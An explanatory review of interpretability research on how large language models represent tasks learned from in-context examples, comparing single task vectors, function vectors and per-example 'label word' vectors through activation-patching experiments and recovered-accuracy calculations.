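# One task vector or several: how large language models represent tasks learned from examples in the prompt

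## What a task vector is, and three ways a task could need several

In-context learning is the ability of a large language model to perform a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to the model's weights (the numbers that training fixed). Take the prompt

> France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Germany →

A capable model continues with "Berlin". The prompt contains neither an instruction nor the word "capital", and both pairs would fit "give the largest city" equally well. The model has only these pairs and its training to go on. Yet between reading the pairs and writing the answer, it must hold the information that the task is to give the capital. Where in the model is that information, and is it all in one place?

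One answer is that the model compresses the examples into a single list of numbers, a task vector, and then uses that vector to process the new country. Hendel, Geva and Globerson proposed and tested this account in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023), at about the same time as other groups reported similar vectors. In rival accounts, the information stays spread over several vectors, though these accounts differ a good deal on what those vectors are.

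Each input-output pair is an example (many papers say "demonstration"), and the new input, Germany, is the query. The arrow is the separator; other prompts use a colon or the word "is" instead. The last separator comes just before the model's answer. A few-shot prompt contains examples, and a zero-shot prompt contains only the query and its separator.

### Hidden states and attention heads

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and revises that list layer by layer. The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. LLaMA 7B, which is used throughout this literature, has 32 layers, and each of its hidden states has 4,096 numbers. If every word and mark in the capitals prompt were one token, the prompt would have ten tokens and the model would compute 320 hidden states before producing "Berlin".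 Any of them could carry part of the task.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write the update at the last token as

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + m(ℓ) + Σⱼ a(ℓ, j)

Here h(ℓ) is the hidden state after layer ℓ, m(ℓ) is the output of a small network that processes each token separately, and a(ℓ, j) is the output of attention head j. Attention heads move information between tokens. Each head assigns weights to the tokens so far and brings over a weighted mixture of information from their hidden states.

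In these models, a token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. The hidden state at "Paris" therefore holds nothing about Japan, while the state at "Tokyo" can reflect both pairs. The last arrow can draw on the whole prompt, and the model converts that arrow's final hidden state into probabilities for the next word. This makes the last arrow the natural place to look for a vector carrying the whole task, though the same hidden state may also hold traces of the query and a partial guess at the answer.

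### Patching

A researcher could train a classifier to recognise the task from a hidden state. If the classifier succeeds, the hidden state contains information about the task, but the model may not use it. Patching tests whether it does. The researcher copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another and observes which behaviour carries over.

1. Run A: give the model the two examples followed by a dummy query, "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Brazil →". Save the hidden state at the last arrow at some layer, say layer 14.
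2. Run B: give the model only "Germany →". When the computation reaches layer 14, overwrite the hidden state at the arrow with the saved one.
3. Let the remaining layers finish, and record the answer.
4. Compare it with the model's answer to "Germany →" without the patch, and with its answer when the two examples precede "Germany →".
5. Repeat with many queries and at other layers.

If run B now produces "Berlin", the copied vector contained the task, because nothing else in run B indicates that the task is to name capitals. If run B produces "Brasília", the vector contained an answer already computed for Brazil. Hendel and colleagues introduced the dummy query to tell these outcomes apart.

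Todd and colleagues add their vector to the existing hidden state, whereas Hendel and colleagues overwrite it. Adding keeps the existing state but requires choosing how strongly to add the vector. Most experimenters also try many layers and report the best one, which slightly inflates the result unless they choose the layer on one set of queries and test it on another. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, set aside 50 queries for choosing the layer.

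In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) distinguish two directions of patching. Copying a state from a run that works into one that fails can show that the state is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Testing whether the state is necessary requires the reverse, which is to copy a state from a failing run into a working one and see whether the behaviour breaks. Task-vector experiments mostly use the first direction. Heimersheim and Nanda also point out that a hidden state at a given layer already contains the results of all earlier layers. Patching a single vector at layer 14 of the last arrow can therefore succeed even if, at layer 8, the task existed only as separate pieces at "Paris" and "Tokyo".

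A failed patch is also ambiguous. Li and colleagues suggest that the model may never have condensed the task into that one state, or that the state may hold the task in a form the later layers cannot use in a prompt without examples.

### How much of the task a vector recovers

Patching one query gives a right or wrong answer. Over many queries it gives an accuracy, and that accuracy means little until two others stand beside it. The zero-shot accuracy is the floor, what the model manages with no examples and no patch. The few-shot accuracy is the ceiling, what it manages with the examples in front of it. The share recovered is

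(patched − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A share of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a share of 1 means it had as much effect as the examples do. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Chain-of-Thought*, use this formula. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, scale patching effects the same way, but measure the gap between the model's raw scores for a right and a wrong answer.

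Suppose a model names 10% of capitals correctly with no examples, 90% with examples and 70% with the patch. The patch then recovers (70 − 10) / (90 − 10), or 75%, of the improvement that examples give. If the model instead gets 60% with no examples, because a country name and an arrow are enough of a hint, the patch recovers only (70 − 60) / (90 − 60), or a third. Dividing patched accuracy by few-shot accuracy gives 78% in both cases. Li and colleagues report this ratio, so their figures can't be compared directly with recovered shares.

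The share can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. It exceeds 1 when the patched model outperforms the model with examples, and it falls below 0 when the patch makes performance worse. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026), which uses the formula for a different purpose, describes a negative value as a shift away from the score of the run that supplied the state. The share is also unstable when the floor and ceiling are close together, because dividing by a small number magnifies noise. Some papers don't calculate a share. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts a task vector as formed if its performance is close to few-shot performance and exceeds zero-shot performance, but it doesn't define "close".

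Accuracy is a coarse measure. A vector that raises "Berlin" from the hundredth most likely continuation to the second does not improve it. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore prefer continuous measures for exploring a model, though they grant that accuracy suits a final check of whether the model gets the answer right.

### Knowledge tasks, rule-induction tasks and the 50% problem

*Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) divides tasks into two families. In a knowledge task, such as naming a country's capital, the model has largely learned the input-output pairs in training. The examples only have to indicate which fact about the country the user wants. In a rule-induction task, the examples define the rule, and it takes several of them together to determine it. The paper uses an arbitrary length threshold, where the answer is 0 if a string has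 fewer than six characters and 1 otherwise.

> cat → 0, monkeys → 1, dog →

The answer here is 0, but the two examples fit several rules. The minimum length for a 1 could be four, five, six or seven, or the rule might even be "1 for plurals". Each further example rules out some possibilities, but no single example is enough to identify the rule, whereas "France → Paris" alone nearly identifies the capitals task.

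*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) drew a similar contrast earlier, between task recognition and task learning. In task recognition, the model identifies a familiar task from the inputs and labels, even without knowing which label goes with which input. In task learning, it learns a new mapping from the input-label pairs. This distinction concerns what a model does with its examples, whereas the contrast above concerns the tasks themselves. Neither sorts every case neatly. For example, "Given a, b, c, answer c" doesn't really fit as either a stored fact or an arbitrary threshold. Zheng and colleagues call their division an operational contrast, not a complete taxonomy.

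Accuracy can be misleading on two-label tasks such as the length rule, because a model that picks labels at random is right 50% of the time if half the strings should get a 0 and half a 1. The zero-shot floor does not account for this and can be close to zero. Without examples, nothing in the prompt suggests that the answer should be a digit, so the model may continue with an ordinary word, and Zheng and colleagues count any answer other than 0 or 1 as wrong.

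Suppose the floor is zero, few-shot accuracy is 80%, and a patched vector brings accuracy to 50%. The formula gives a share of 62.5%. But a vector that carried only "answer with a 0 or a 1", and nothing about length, would get the same share. If we replace the floor with 50%, the share becomes (50 − 50) / (80 − 50) = 0.

Knowing which labels to write is part of the task, and a score measured from the zero-shot floor includes it. The 50% floor isolates the rule, so it is the right one for testing whether one vector can hold a rule. Patched scores below 50% usually mean that the model has failed to keep to the labels. If one label is more common than the other, the floor should be the accuracy of always giving the more common label, which is above 50%.

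### One prompt, many prompts, or many examples

A single task vector is one vector meant to carry the whole task. It may come from a single prompt or be an average, so "single" does not mean the same as "averaged", although much of this literature makes them sound alike.

Hendel and colleagues take their task vector from one prompt, with one set of examples and one dummy query. Todd and colleagues average the outputs of a few selected attention heads at the last token over many prompts for the same task, then sum these averages to get a function vector. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, also sum head outputs but don't average them over prompts, so each prompt has its own function vector. Zheng and colleagues describe the task vector of earlier work as an average over prompts and cite Hendel and colleagues, whose procedure uses only one prompt.

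Averaging vectors over many prompts can make the result better or worse than a vector from a single prompt. Suppose, as a simplification, that the hidden state at the last arrow is the sum of a task part, a query part and a part that depends on the particular examples. Averaging over a hundred prompts preserves the task part, which they share, and averages out differences in the other two. If each prompt has five examples, the mean also draws on up to 500 examples, whereas the model ordinarily has five. An averaged vector can therefore outperform anything the model had available while answering one prompt, and Zheng and colleagues note that such averaging is not feasible in normal use. But if each prompt's vector encodes the rule in a way that depends on its own examples, the mean may lose the rule even though every individual vector had it.

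Zheng and colleagues also test a different kind of mean, which averages the hidden states at the answer tokens of the examples within one prompt. This might do little damage for capitals, since "Paris" and "Tokyo" illustrate the same relation. But for the length rule, it would average the state at a 0 with the state at a 1, and the boundary lies in the difference between them.

### Three meanings of "several vectors"

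Papers that argue against a single task vector make at least three different claims, and any one of them could be true of a task without the others.

**One vector per example.** The model may store what each pair contributes in the hidden state at that pair's answer token, so the capitals prompt would have one vector at "Paris" and another at "Tokyo". Zheng and colleagues call these local task vectors and test them by copying the states at all the answer tokens into a prompt with the same number of examples but random labels. A task can also have both per-example vectors and a single overall vector. Wang and colleagues extract a vector vᵢ for each example by blocking the last separator from drawing on any of the others, then test how closely a weighted sum w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ reproduces the vector of the full prompt. Where such a sum works, the task has n vectors at the examples and one at the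 last separator, so whether it has one or several depends on where in the model you look.

**One vector per part of the output.** Suppose the examples read "France → Paris, French" and "Japan → Tokyo, Japanese". The model now has to write a capital and then a language. Each word it writes has its own hidden states, so the model might use one vector for the whole answer or form one for the capital and another for the language. An experimenter can patch in a vector before the answer begins and grade the two parts separately to see whether the patch still helps with the language. Hendel and colleagues tested only one-token answers, so this possibility could not arise in their experiments.

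**A task could need one vector per step.** Yang and colleagues study tasks such as "fast → Slow", where the model must find the opposite and then capitalise it. The answer is one word, and the intermediate "slow" never appears in the prompt or the output. If there are two vectors here, they belong to the same token, with one for "opposite" in earlier layers and one for "capitalise" in later layers. Yang and colleagues look for them by patching the averaged state from "fast → Slow" prompts into prompts without examples, then scoring the answers separately against plain opposites and plain capitalisation.

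Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for another. The length rule may well need a vector for every example, but its answer is a single digit with no parts, so it provides no evidence about vectors for parts of an answer. A model that uses separate vectors for capital and language might still compress all its examples of capitals into one vector. The claims are easy to confuse because "subtask vector" can mean a vector for one field of an answer or for one step of a hidden computation. Zheng and colleagues cite work on subtask vectors as consistent with their own case for per-example vectors. Both kinds of vector do count against one averaged vector that serves every task, but for different reasons.

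## One vector for capitals, antonyms and translation

The single-vector account dates from October 2023, when two groups independently published versions of it. Hendel and colleagues started from learning theory, while Todd and colleagues searched models for the attention heads that matter most to in-context learning.

### Splitting the model in two

In learning theory, a learner often starts with a fixed family of functions and uses training examples to pick one. When fitting a straight line, for example, the family is y = ax + b, and the learner no longer needs the examples once they have set a and b. Hendel and colleagues asked whether in-context learning works like this. A model could instead keep every example, find the one most like the new query and adapt its answer, as nearest-neighbour methods do. Such a model would never condense the examples, so there would be no task vector to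 find.

Write S for the examples, x for the query and T([S, x]) for the model's answer to the full prompt. The account is then

T([S, x]) = f(x; A(S))

Here A turns the examples into a vector θ without using the query, and f answers the query from θ without using the examples. Hendel and colleagues locate both inside a single run of the model. At the last separator, the layers up to some layer L compute A, and the remaining layers compute f. An ordinary run doesn't enforce this separation, because every layer at the last separator can use both the examples and the query.

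Patching with a dummy query keeps learning the task separate from applying it, because θ can contain nothing about the real query and the zero-shot prompt gives f no examples to use. Hendel and colleagues also tried keeping the real query and blocking the separator from attending to it, but this performed poorly, perhaps because the model saw nothing like a partly blocked prompt in training.

The theory does not specify L, so the researchers tried a range of layers and kept the best one on a development set. Accuracy peaked at an intermediate layer, and at a similar one in models of quite different size and depth. A peak in the middle would be expected, because at an early layer the model has not yet extracted the task from the examples, and at a late one too few layers remain to compute a new answer.

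### Eighteen tasks, seven models

The experiments covered 18 tasks. Six were algorithmic, such as giving the next letter of the alphabet or the last item of a list. Four were translation tasks, four were linguistic (plurals, antonyms and two verb forms), and four tested knowledge, such as a country's capital or a person's native language. The seven models, all with public weights, were LLaMA 7B, 13B and 30B, GPT-J 6B, and Pythia 2.8B, 6.9B and 12B.

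Averaged over the tasks, the patched models kept around 80–90% of their few-shot accuracy. With neither examples nor a patch, they reached only 10–20%. Results varied a good deal between tasks, as those for LLaMA 7B show. The last column gives the share recovered, calculated with the formula.

| Task (LLaMA 7B) | No examples | Patched vector | Examples | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country → capital | 28% | 82% | 80% | 104% |
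| Antonyms | 33% | 74% | 70% | 111% |
| French → English | 15% | 66% | 70% | 93% |
| English → French | 4% | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Last item of a list | 3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| First item of a list | 87% | 98% | 100% | 85% |
| Lowercase → uppercase | 0% | 60% | 100% | 60% |

For capitals and antonyms, one vector works as well as all the examples. The shares above 100% come from gaps of two and four points, which could easily be chance. For uppercasing, the vector recovers only 60%, even though this is surely the easiest task in the table and the model never fails at it with examples. In both larger LLaMA models, the vector brings uppercasing to 90% or more, so the task itself doesn't seem to cause the shortfall.

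The worst results come from the smallest model. Pythia 2.8B translates English into Spanish with 76% accuracy from examples but only 26% from the vector, against a baseline of 10%. The vector therefore recovers about a quarter of the gain over the baseline, compared with 92% for Spanish to English. Hendel and colleagues don't discuss this asymmetry, and the patching result alone isn't enough to determine its cause.

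The overall result held up when Ding, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos*, reran the method on the same 18 tasks with five of the seven models, as a baseline for their own trained vectors. Accuracy averaged 12.5% with no examples, 86.8% with five examples and 75.8% with the task vector, which therefore recovered 85% of the gain from the examples.

### Do the vectors track the task?

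If θ represents the task, different examples of the same task should give similar vectors. Hendel and colleagues extracted 50 vectors per task from LLaMA 7B, changing the examples and the dummy query each time. They plotted the vectors with t-SNE, which draws long lists of numbers as points on a flat map while keeping close neighbours close. Each task formed its own cluster, and tasks of the same category lay near one another. The map can distort distances, but they also measured the distances between the original vectors and found that vectors for the same task were closer together than vectors for different tasks.

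They also converted θ directly into probabilities over words, a step the model normally applies only to the output of its last layer. In LLaMA 13B, the top words for the capitals task included "capital" and "cities", and those for French to English included "English" and "translate". None of these words appeared in the prompt. This evidence is less consistent than the clustering, since for Pythia 12B the same procedure yields mostly single letters and words like "the" and "in".

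As with a trained classifier, neither analysis shows that the model uses θ.

### A vector for one task among examples of another

Recovering accuracy in a zero-shot prompt shows that the model *can* use the vector, but not that it normally does. In an ordinary run, the layers after L can still use the examples directly. Perhaps they do, and the vector is a by-product that the model uses only when the prompt has no examples.

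Hendel and colleagues tested this by setting the two sources against each other. Take a prompt that illustrates "next letter":

> a → b, f → g, m →

The model should answer "n". The experimenter now overwrites the hidden state at layer L of the last arrow with a vector taken from a prompt for uppercasing. The examples stay in the prompt, and the later layers can still use them. The answer should still be "n" if the model gets its task from the examples at that stage, and "M" if it gets the task from the vector.

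| Task A, in the examples | Task B, in the vector | Accuracy on A, no patch | Accuracy on B, patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | To uppercase | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Last item of a list | First item of a list | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Present → past tense | Present → "-ing" form | 0.96 | 0.95 |

In all three pairs, the answers mostly followed the vector, even though the examples in the prompt showed a different task. This is stronger evidence than zero-shot recovery because the model could have followed the examples instead. After layer L, the hidden state at the last separator affects the answer more than the examples do.

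The list pair is weaker evidence than the other two, because LLaMA 7B gives the first item of a list 87% of the time even with no examples. A patch that merely erased the "last item" task could therefore produce first items without encoding any task. This objection doesn't apply to the other two pairs, since none of the seven models ever produced the uppercase letter or the "-ing" form without examples or a patch.

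Hendel and colleagues report only the accuracy on task B in the patched runs, so the remaining fifth of outputs in the first two rows could be answers to task A or other mistakes. The test also covers only what happens after layer L, so the model may still represent the task in separate pieces before that.

### From one prompt to an average

Each of these vectors comes from one prompt, but Zheng and colleagues are not the only researchers to describe the method as an average. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) credits both 2023 papers but describes task vectors as typically an average over the arrow tokens of many prompts. In *Task Vectors Can Be Linearly Decomposed into Interpretable and Controllable Components*, Horiba, Cho and Yakoh (2026) adapt the extraction method of Hendel and colleagues but average over 256 queries, after subtracting the hidden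 state that each query produces on its own. Todd and colleagues had already likened the concurrent work by Hendel and colleagues to an average they had tried.

Averaging can lose a rule, so an averaged vector's failure on some task does not refute Hendel and colleagues' proposal. The clusters suggest that averaging does little harm on their 18 tasks, since the vectors were already close together, but this may not hold for other tasks.

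Todd and colleagues tried averaging the hidden state at the last token over many prompts for a task. When they added this average to GPT-J at layer 12, the model produced antonyms in a zero-shot prompt with 24.3% accuracy. Adding it at layer 9 raised accuracy over six tasks only from 5.5% to 9.5%. They suspected that the hidden state mixes the task with a lot of other information, and set out to find the components that carry the task.

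### Building a function vector

The candidates they scored were GPT-J's 448 attention heads, 16 in each of its 28 layers.

1. Run the model on 100 prompts for a task, each with ten examples. Record the output of every head at the last token, and average each head's outputs over the prompts. Call the average for head j in layer ℓ ā(ℓ, j).
2. Make 25 corrupted prompts by shuffling the answers among the examples, so that "France" might precede "Tokyo". Record the probability p that the model assigns to the right answer for the query.
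3. Run a corrupted prompt again, replacing the output of a single head with its average ā(ℓ, j). Record the new probability p′.
4. The difference p′ − p is that head's causal effect on that prompt. Average it over all corrupted prompts and all tasks (18 of them for GPT-J).
5. Keep the heads with the largest average effect.

For GPT-J they kept ten heads, because adding more brought little improvement on most tasks. For the largest model, Llama 2 70B, they kept 100 out of 5,120. The function vector for a task t is the sum of the averages for the chosen set of heads H:

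v(t) = Σ ā(ℓ, j), over all heads (ℓ, j) in H

Every task's vector is computed from the average outputs of the same ten heads, so the vectors for capitals and antonyms differ only in the prompts used for the averages. To use a vector, the experimenter adds it to the last token's hidden state about a third of the way through the model.

Todd and colleagues kept only test queries that the model answers correctly with ten examples, so the ceiling here is 100%. These are the averages over six tasks, among them capitals, antonyms and English to French:

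| Model | Shuffled examples | With function vector | No examples | With function vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

The function vector works much better when the prompt contains shuffled examples than when it contains none. Shuffled examples still show the format and the kind of answer (a capital city, a French word), so the vector only has to supply the relation between input and output, whereas in a zero-shot prompt it has to supply the format and the kind of answer as well. Accuracy also varies by task. With a function vector and no examples, GPT-J gets 83% of capitals right but only 48% of antonyms, 45% of French translations and 20% of past tenses. On 34 other tasks, zero-shot accuracy with the vector averaged 46% for GPT-J and 74% for Llama 2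 70B.

The ten-head vector beats the plain average of hidden states, 57.5% to 9.5%, but this does not show that it beats the single-prompt vector. On the 18 tasks of Hendel and colleagues, Ding and colleagues measured an average of 48.2% for function vectors and 75.8% for the single-prompt vector, which scored higher in all five models. Part of the gap may come from adding the function vector to the hidden state instead of overwriting it.

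### More than a list of likely answers

The capitals vector makes the names of capitals more likely, and the model's own knowledge of a country could then pick out the right one, but this seems to explain only part of the vector's effect. When Todd and colleagues converted the vector directly into words, the top five were Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London and Madrid. They then constructed artificial vectors that favour the same words to the same degree and used them in place of the real one. Matching the top 100 words gave 58% on capitals, compared with 83% for the real vector, and 5% on antonyms, compared with 48%. Even matching the whole vocabulary did not restore full accuracy on any of six tasks, though it came close for translation into French.

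Antonyms also show that the vector v can't work simply by shifting a word's representation onto that of its opposite. If it did, then big + v = small and small + v = big. Adding the two equations gives 2v = 0, so v would have to be zero. The later layers must therefore respond to v differently for different words. Consistent with this, v has almost no effect when added near the end of the model, where few layers remain to respond. Todd and colleagues conclude that the vector triggers a procedure the model already has, and does not carry out the task by itself. They also found that sums of function vectors can sometimes perform combined tasks.

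In a small model, a function vector may convey the kind of answer but not the relation. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) built a variant of the function vector for GPT-2 small by subtracting from each head's output what that head would produce on average text. With the capitals vector added, GPT-2 answered all 120 test queries with a capital city, but almost never the right one.

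Adler and colleagues also picked heads with a method that takes less compute, which measures how far a head's output on task prompts departs from that average. In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, only two or three of their ten heads were also among those the causal method picked. When the heads' raw outputs were summed into a vector, their heads scored 79% on antonyms and the causally chosen ones 57%. On capitals, their heads scored 1% and the causally chosen ones 91%. For antonyms, two largely different sets of heads each yield a working vector, so it is hard to speak of a single function vector for a task.

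### Instructions, examples and multiple choice

A user can also ask for capitals with an instruction, such as "Map a country to its capital city." If a model has one representation of the task, an instruction and a set of examples should produce the same vector. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025), Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues extended the function-vector method to instructions and compared the results on about 50 tasks, mainly in Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters.

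Step 2 was difficult because an instruction has no answers to shuffle. They used three substitutes: strings of tokens as probable as the instruction but unrelated to it, passages of ordinary text, and instructions for other tasks. The resulting vectors worked, raising zero-shot accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. But they came mostly from different heads than the vectors made from examples. Of the top 20 heads for instructions, seven were also in the top 20 for examples in the 3B models, and four in the 8B models.

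Adding both vectors at once usually gave higher accuracy than adding either alone, which suggests that they hold different information. Davidson and colleagues also tried adding the same vector twice. In some models this worked about as well, so part of the benefit comes from adding a larger vector rather than from extra information. The difference in attention heads is the firmer result. They note that failing to find a common representation does not prove that none exists, and that they did not test the vectors of Hendel and colleagues.

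Changing the format of the examples can have a similar effect. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted function vectors for seven relations, including antonyms and translation, from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. They used Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models of up to 72 billion parameters. For the same relation, the vectors from the two formats were nearly at right angles.

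In one of their tests, the prompt shows three pairs of antonyms, then two English words with their French translations, and then the query "salty". Without intervention, Llama 3.1 70B leans towards the French for "salty" and gives "sweet" a probability of 2%. An antonym vector from open-ended English prompts raises the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points, while an antonym vector from French prompts favours the beginnings of French words for "sweet". An antonym vector from multiple-choice prompts raises the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points, because every answer in those prompts is a letter in brackets.

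Todd and colleagues found their vectors fairly robust to changes of format, but their 20 templates differed only in prefixes and punctuation. Multiple choice changes the answer itself from a word to a letter, so it is arguably a different task. It is harder to say that of the French case. Opiełka and colleagues found other heads whose summed output stays similar across formats and favours "sweet" in all three cases, but those vectors had a smaller effect overall and almost none in zero-shot prompts. The vector that gets a model to perform a task seems to represent something like "antonyms, answered in this format".

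All of this is consistent with the original claim, which was about a single prompt with examples in a single format. But it is evidence against taking "one vector per task" to mean that the same vector represents the task however it is posed.

### The limits Hendel and colleagues stated

Hendel and colleagues listed the main limits of their work. Their tasks were simple, with answers one token long, and they did not know whether the account would extend to harder tasks such as arithmetic reasoning. They did not explain how the model forms the vector or how the later layers use it. They also wrote that their approach "focuses on cases where a single task vector suffices", and that more complex cases might need something more elaborate.

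That last restriction limits what the 80–90% figure can support. All 18 tasks use relations that appear many times in a model's training data, and one or two examples are enough to identify most of them. None of the tasks uses a rule that the experimenters made up, such as a cut-off at six characters.

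## Sorting by a rule that only the examples define

Zheng and colleagues tested rules of this kind. They patched a single vector, much as Hendel and colleagues had done, and compared it with a set of per-example vectors from the answer tokens of a prompt. They concluded that when it takes several examples to determine the rule, no single vector carries the task and the model relies on the per-example vectors instead. They have good evidence that the answer tokens carry the rule, but their evidence against a single vector is weaker.

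### Four sorting tasks and five knowledge tasks

Their rule-induction tasks are all sorting tasks, in which the model must label each input 0 or 1. Neuroscientists have long used similar tasks with animals and people, who see one labelled item after another until they learn to sort new ones.

| Task | Rule | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Simple strings | 1 if longer than five characters, otherwise 0 | abaabb → 1, aab → 0 |
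| Complex strings | The same rule, with more varied letters | aFeXGb → 1, axvb → 0 |
| Digits | 1 if the digit is 5 or more, otherwise 0 | 7 → 1, 4 → 0 |
| 2-D points | 1 if y is at least as large as x, otherwise 0 | (0,1) → 1, (7,4) → 0 |

The five knowledge tasks are naming a country's capital, an adjective's antonym, the native language of a place, a person's profession, and a person's religion.

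Accuracy with one example supports the division between the two families. With one example, LLaMA 7B gets 68% of capitals and 37% of simple strings right, compared with 86% and 79% with the full set. On 2-D points, its accuracy with one example is 0%. Copying the only label in the prompt would have been right about half the time, so the model must be writing something other than a label.

LLaMA can split two strings of equal length into different numbers of tokens. For the string tasks, Zheng and colleagues therefore inserted a "~" to force equal splits, then removed its token before running the model. Accuracy was the same with and without this step.

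### Patching one state, or one per example

Zheng and colleagues copied the single vector into a zero-shot prompt, using either the state from one prompt or the mean over many. For the per-example vectors they needed a different procedure:

1. Give the model a prompt with correctly labelled examples, such as "cat → 0, monkeys → 1, dog →". Save the hidden state at every answer token at some layer.
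2. Give it a second prompt with the same number of examples but random labels.
3. At the same layer, overwrite the state at each answer token with a saved one. Let the remaining layers finish, and record the answer to the query.

The random labels carry no information about length, so any accuracy above chance should come from the copied states. The experimenter copies nothing into the last separator, so the model has to move the information there from the answer tokens, as it would in an ordinary run.

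A model can sort correctly without forming a single task vector. Any information that affects the answer must eventually reach the last separator, but it doesn't have to be in the form of a rule. The model could compare the query directly with the stored examples, like the nearest-neighbour methods that Hendel and colleagues contrasted with their own account, and copy only the label of the closest match to the separator. A vector taken from a prompt with a dummy query would then contain the label for that query and no rule, so patching it into another prompt would not help with sorting, even though the model sorts well from examples.

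In LLaMA 7B, per-example patches work best at about layers 6–10 and single-vector patches at about layers 12–15. This fits Zheng and colleagues' proposal that the model first moves information from each example to that example's answer token and later, in some tasks, combines this information into one vector.

### What the answer tokens hold

To check that the model needs the answer tokens, Zheng and colleagues set them to zero in more and more of the examples. In the knowledge task, accuracy held up until they had erased every answer token. In the sorting task, it fell gradually with each one they erased. They take the gradual decline as a sign that the rule is spread over many tokens.

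But deleting examples from the prompt would probably produce the same two patterns. One example is nearly enough to identify the capitals task, whereas each missing example leaves the length threshold less certain. The result confirms that the model uses the answer tokens, but the model could still condense their contents into one vector later.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination*, found the same location with a different method. They used two classification tasks, the sentiment of film reviews and the type of a question, and built pairs of prompts that differed only in which label stood for which class. They replaced what the attention heads take from certain tokens in one prompt with what the heads take from the corresponding tokens in the other. In Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the answer tokens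 alone accounted for 91–99% of the examples' effect on the model's scores, and the input tokens for 2–11%.

The state at an answer token must reflect the input it belongs to as well as the label itself. When Chen and colleagues kept the same inputs and labels but broke the pairing between them, the models followed the intended mapping less often. On sentiment, Qwen2.5 7B followed it 54% of the time, down from 85%. This result agrees with earlier work on label words as carriers of information. Like the erasure test, though, the experiment concerns where the information comes from, and is compatible with a single vector at the last separator.

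Zheng and colleagues also asked what a per-example vector contains. It might be a plain record, such as "three characters, label 0", which the model later compares with the query. To test this, they removed information about string length from the vectors before patching. They used a method from neuroscience, demixed principal component analysis, which separates the variation in a set of recordings according to its causes. It gave them ten directions associated with string length, out of the 4,096 dimensions of the hidden state. They then replaced each vector x with

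x′ = m + P(x − m)

where m is the mean vector and P removes the part that lies along those ten directions. If the vectors were plain records, this should ruin the patch, because the model would have labels but no lengths to compare with the query. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the vectors encode "a high-level abstraction" of the rule.

The test makes a plain record of lengths less likely, but it doesn't show what the abstraction is. Information about length could survive outside the ten directions, or in a form that this linear method misses. A single example also can't supply the whole rule. "Short strings get a 0" is more abstract than "three characters, label 0", but it doesn't place the cut-off at six. Either the model combines several such vectors when it answers, or the later answer tokens, which can draw on all the pairs before them, already combine them. In the second case, a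 "per-example" vector near the end of the prompt could hold much of the rule by itself.

### How much of the rule each patch recovers

The table gives results for two models. The single vector is the average over many prompts, and the per-example vectors come from one prompt. Zheng and colleagues report only the accuracies. The two shares are calculated here from those accuracies, with the floor at 50%.

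| Model and task | Examples | Single vector | Per-example vectors | Share, single | Share, per-example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, simple strings | 79% | 63% | 66% | 45% | 55% |
| LLaMA 7B, complex strings | 80% | 56% | 65% | 20% | 50% |
| LLaMA 7B, digits | 69% | 57% | 65% | 37% | 79% |
| LLaMA 7B, 2-D, 16 examples | 67% | 49% | 55% | −6% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, simple strings | 85% | 67% | 74% | 49% | 69% |
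| Qwen2.5 7B, complex strings | 86% | 63% | 72% | 36% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, digits | 78% | 63% | 71% | 46% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 2-D, 16 examples | 75% | 57% | 67% | 28% | 68% |

For Qwen2.5 7B on simple strings, the single vector recovers (67 − 50) / (85 − 50), or 49%, and the per-example vectors recover (74 − 50) / (85 − 50), or 69%.

The per-example vectors score higher in every row. Zheng and colleagues found that scores on most tasks varied by less than a percentage point between random choices of examples, so even the small three-point gap for LLaMA 7B on simple strings is probably real. But the per-example vectors don't restore the full benefit of the examples in any of the eight rows, and in most they fall short by between a quarter and a half of it.

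The single vector's scores also suggest that it carries part of the rule. If half the strings are long and half are short, a vector that carried only the labels could not score 67%. Qwen2.5 7B's averaged vector seems to hold about half of what the examples show about length.

The 2-D results need more caution. If both coordinates are random digits from 0 to 9, y is at least as large as x in 55% of cases, so a model that always answers 1 would score 55%. With eight examples instead of sixteen, LLaMA 7B reaches only 59%, so there is almost no accuracy above that baseline for a patch to recover. In several models, the single-vector scores are also identical for eight and sixteen examples, so both may come from one measurement.

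An averaged single vector has an advantage in comparisons with unaveraged per-example vectors because it draws on far more examples. When both come from one prompt, the single vector's accuracy on simple strings drops to 49% in LLaMA 7B, no better than guessing, which strengthens the case for per-example vectors in that model. In Qwen2.5 7B, the single vector's accuracy drops only to 66%.

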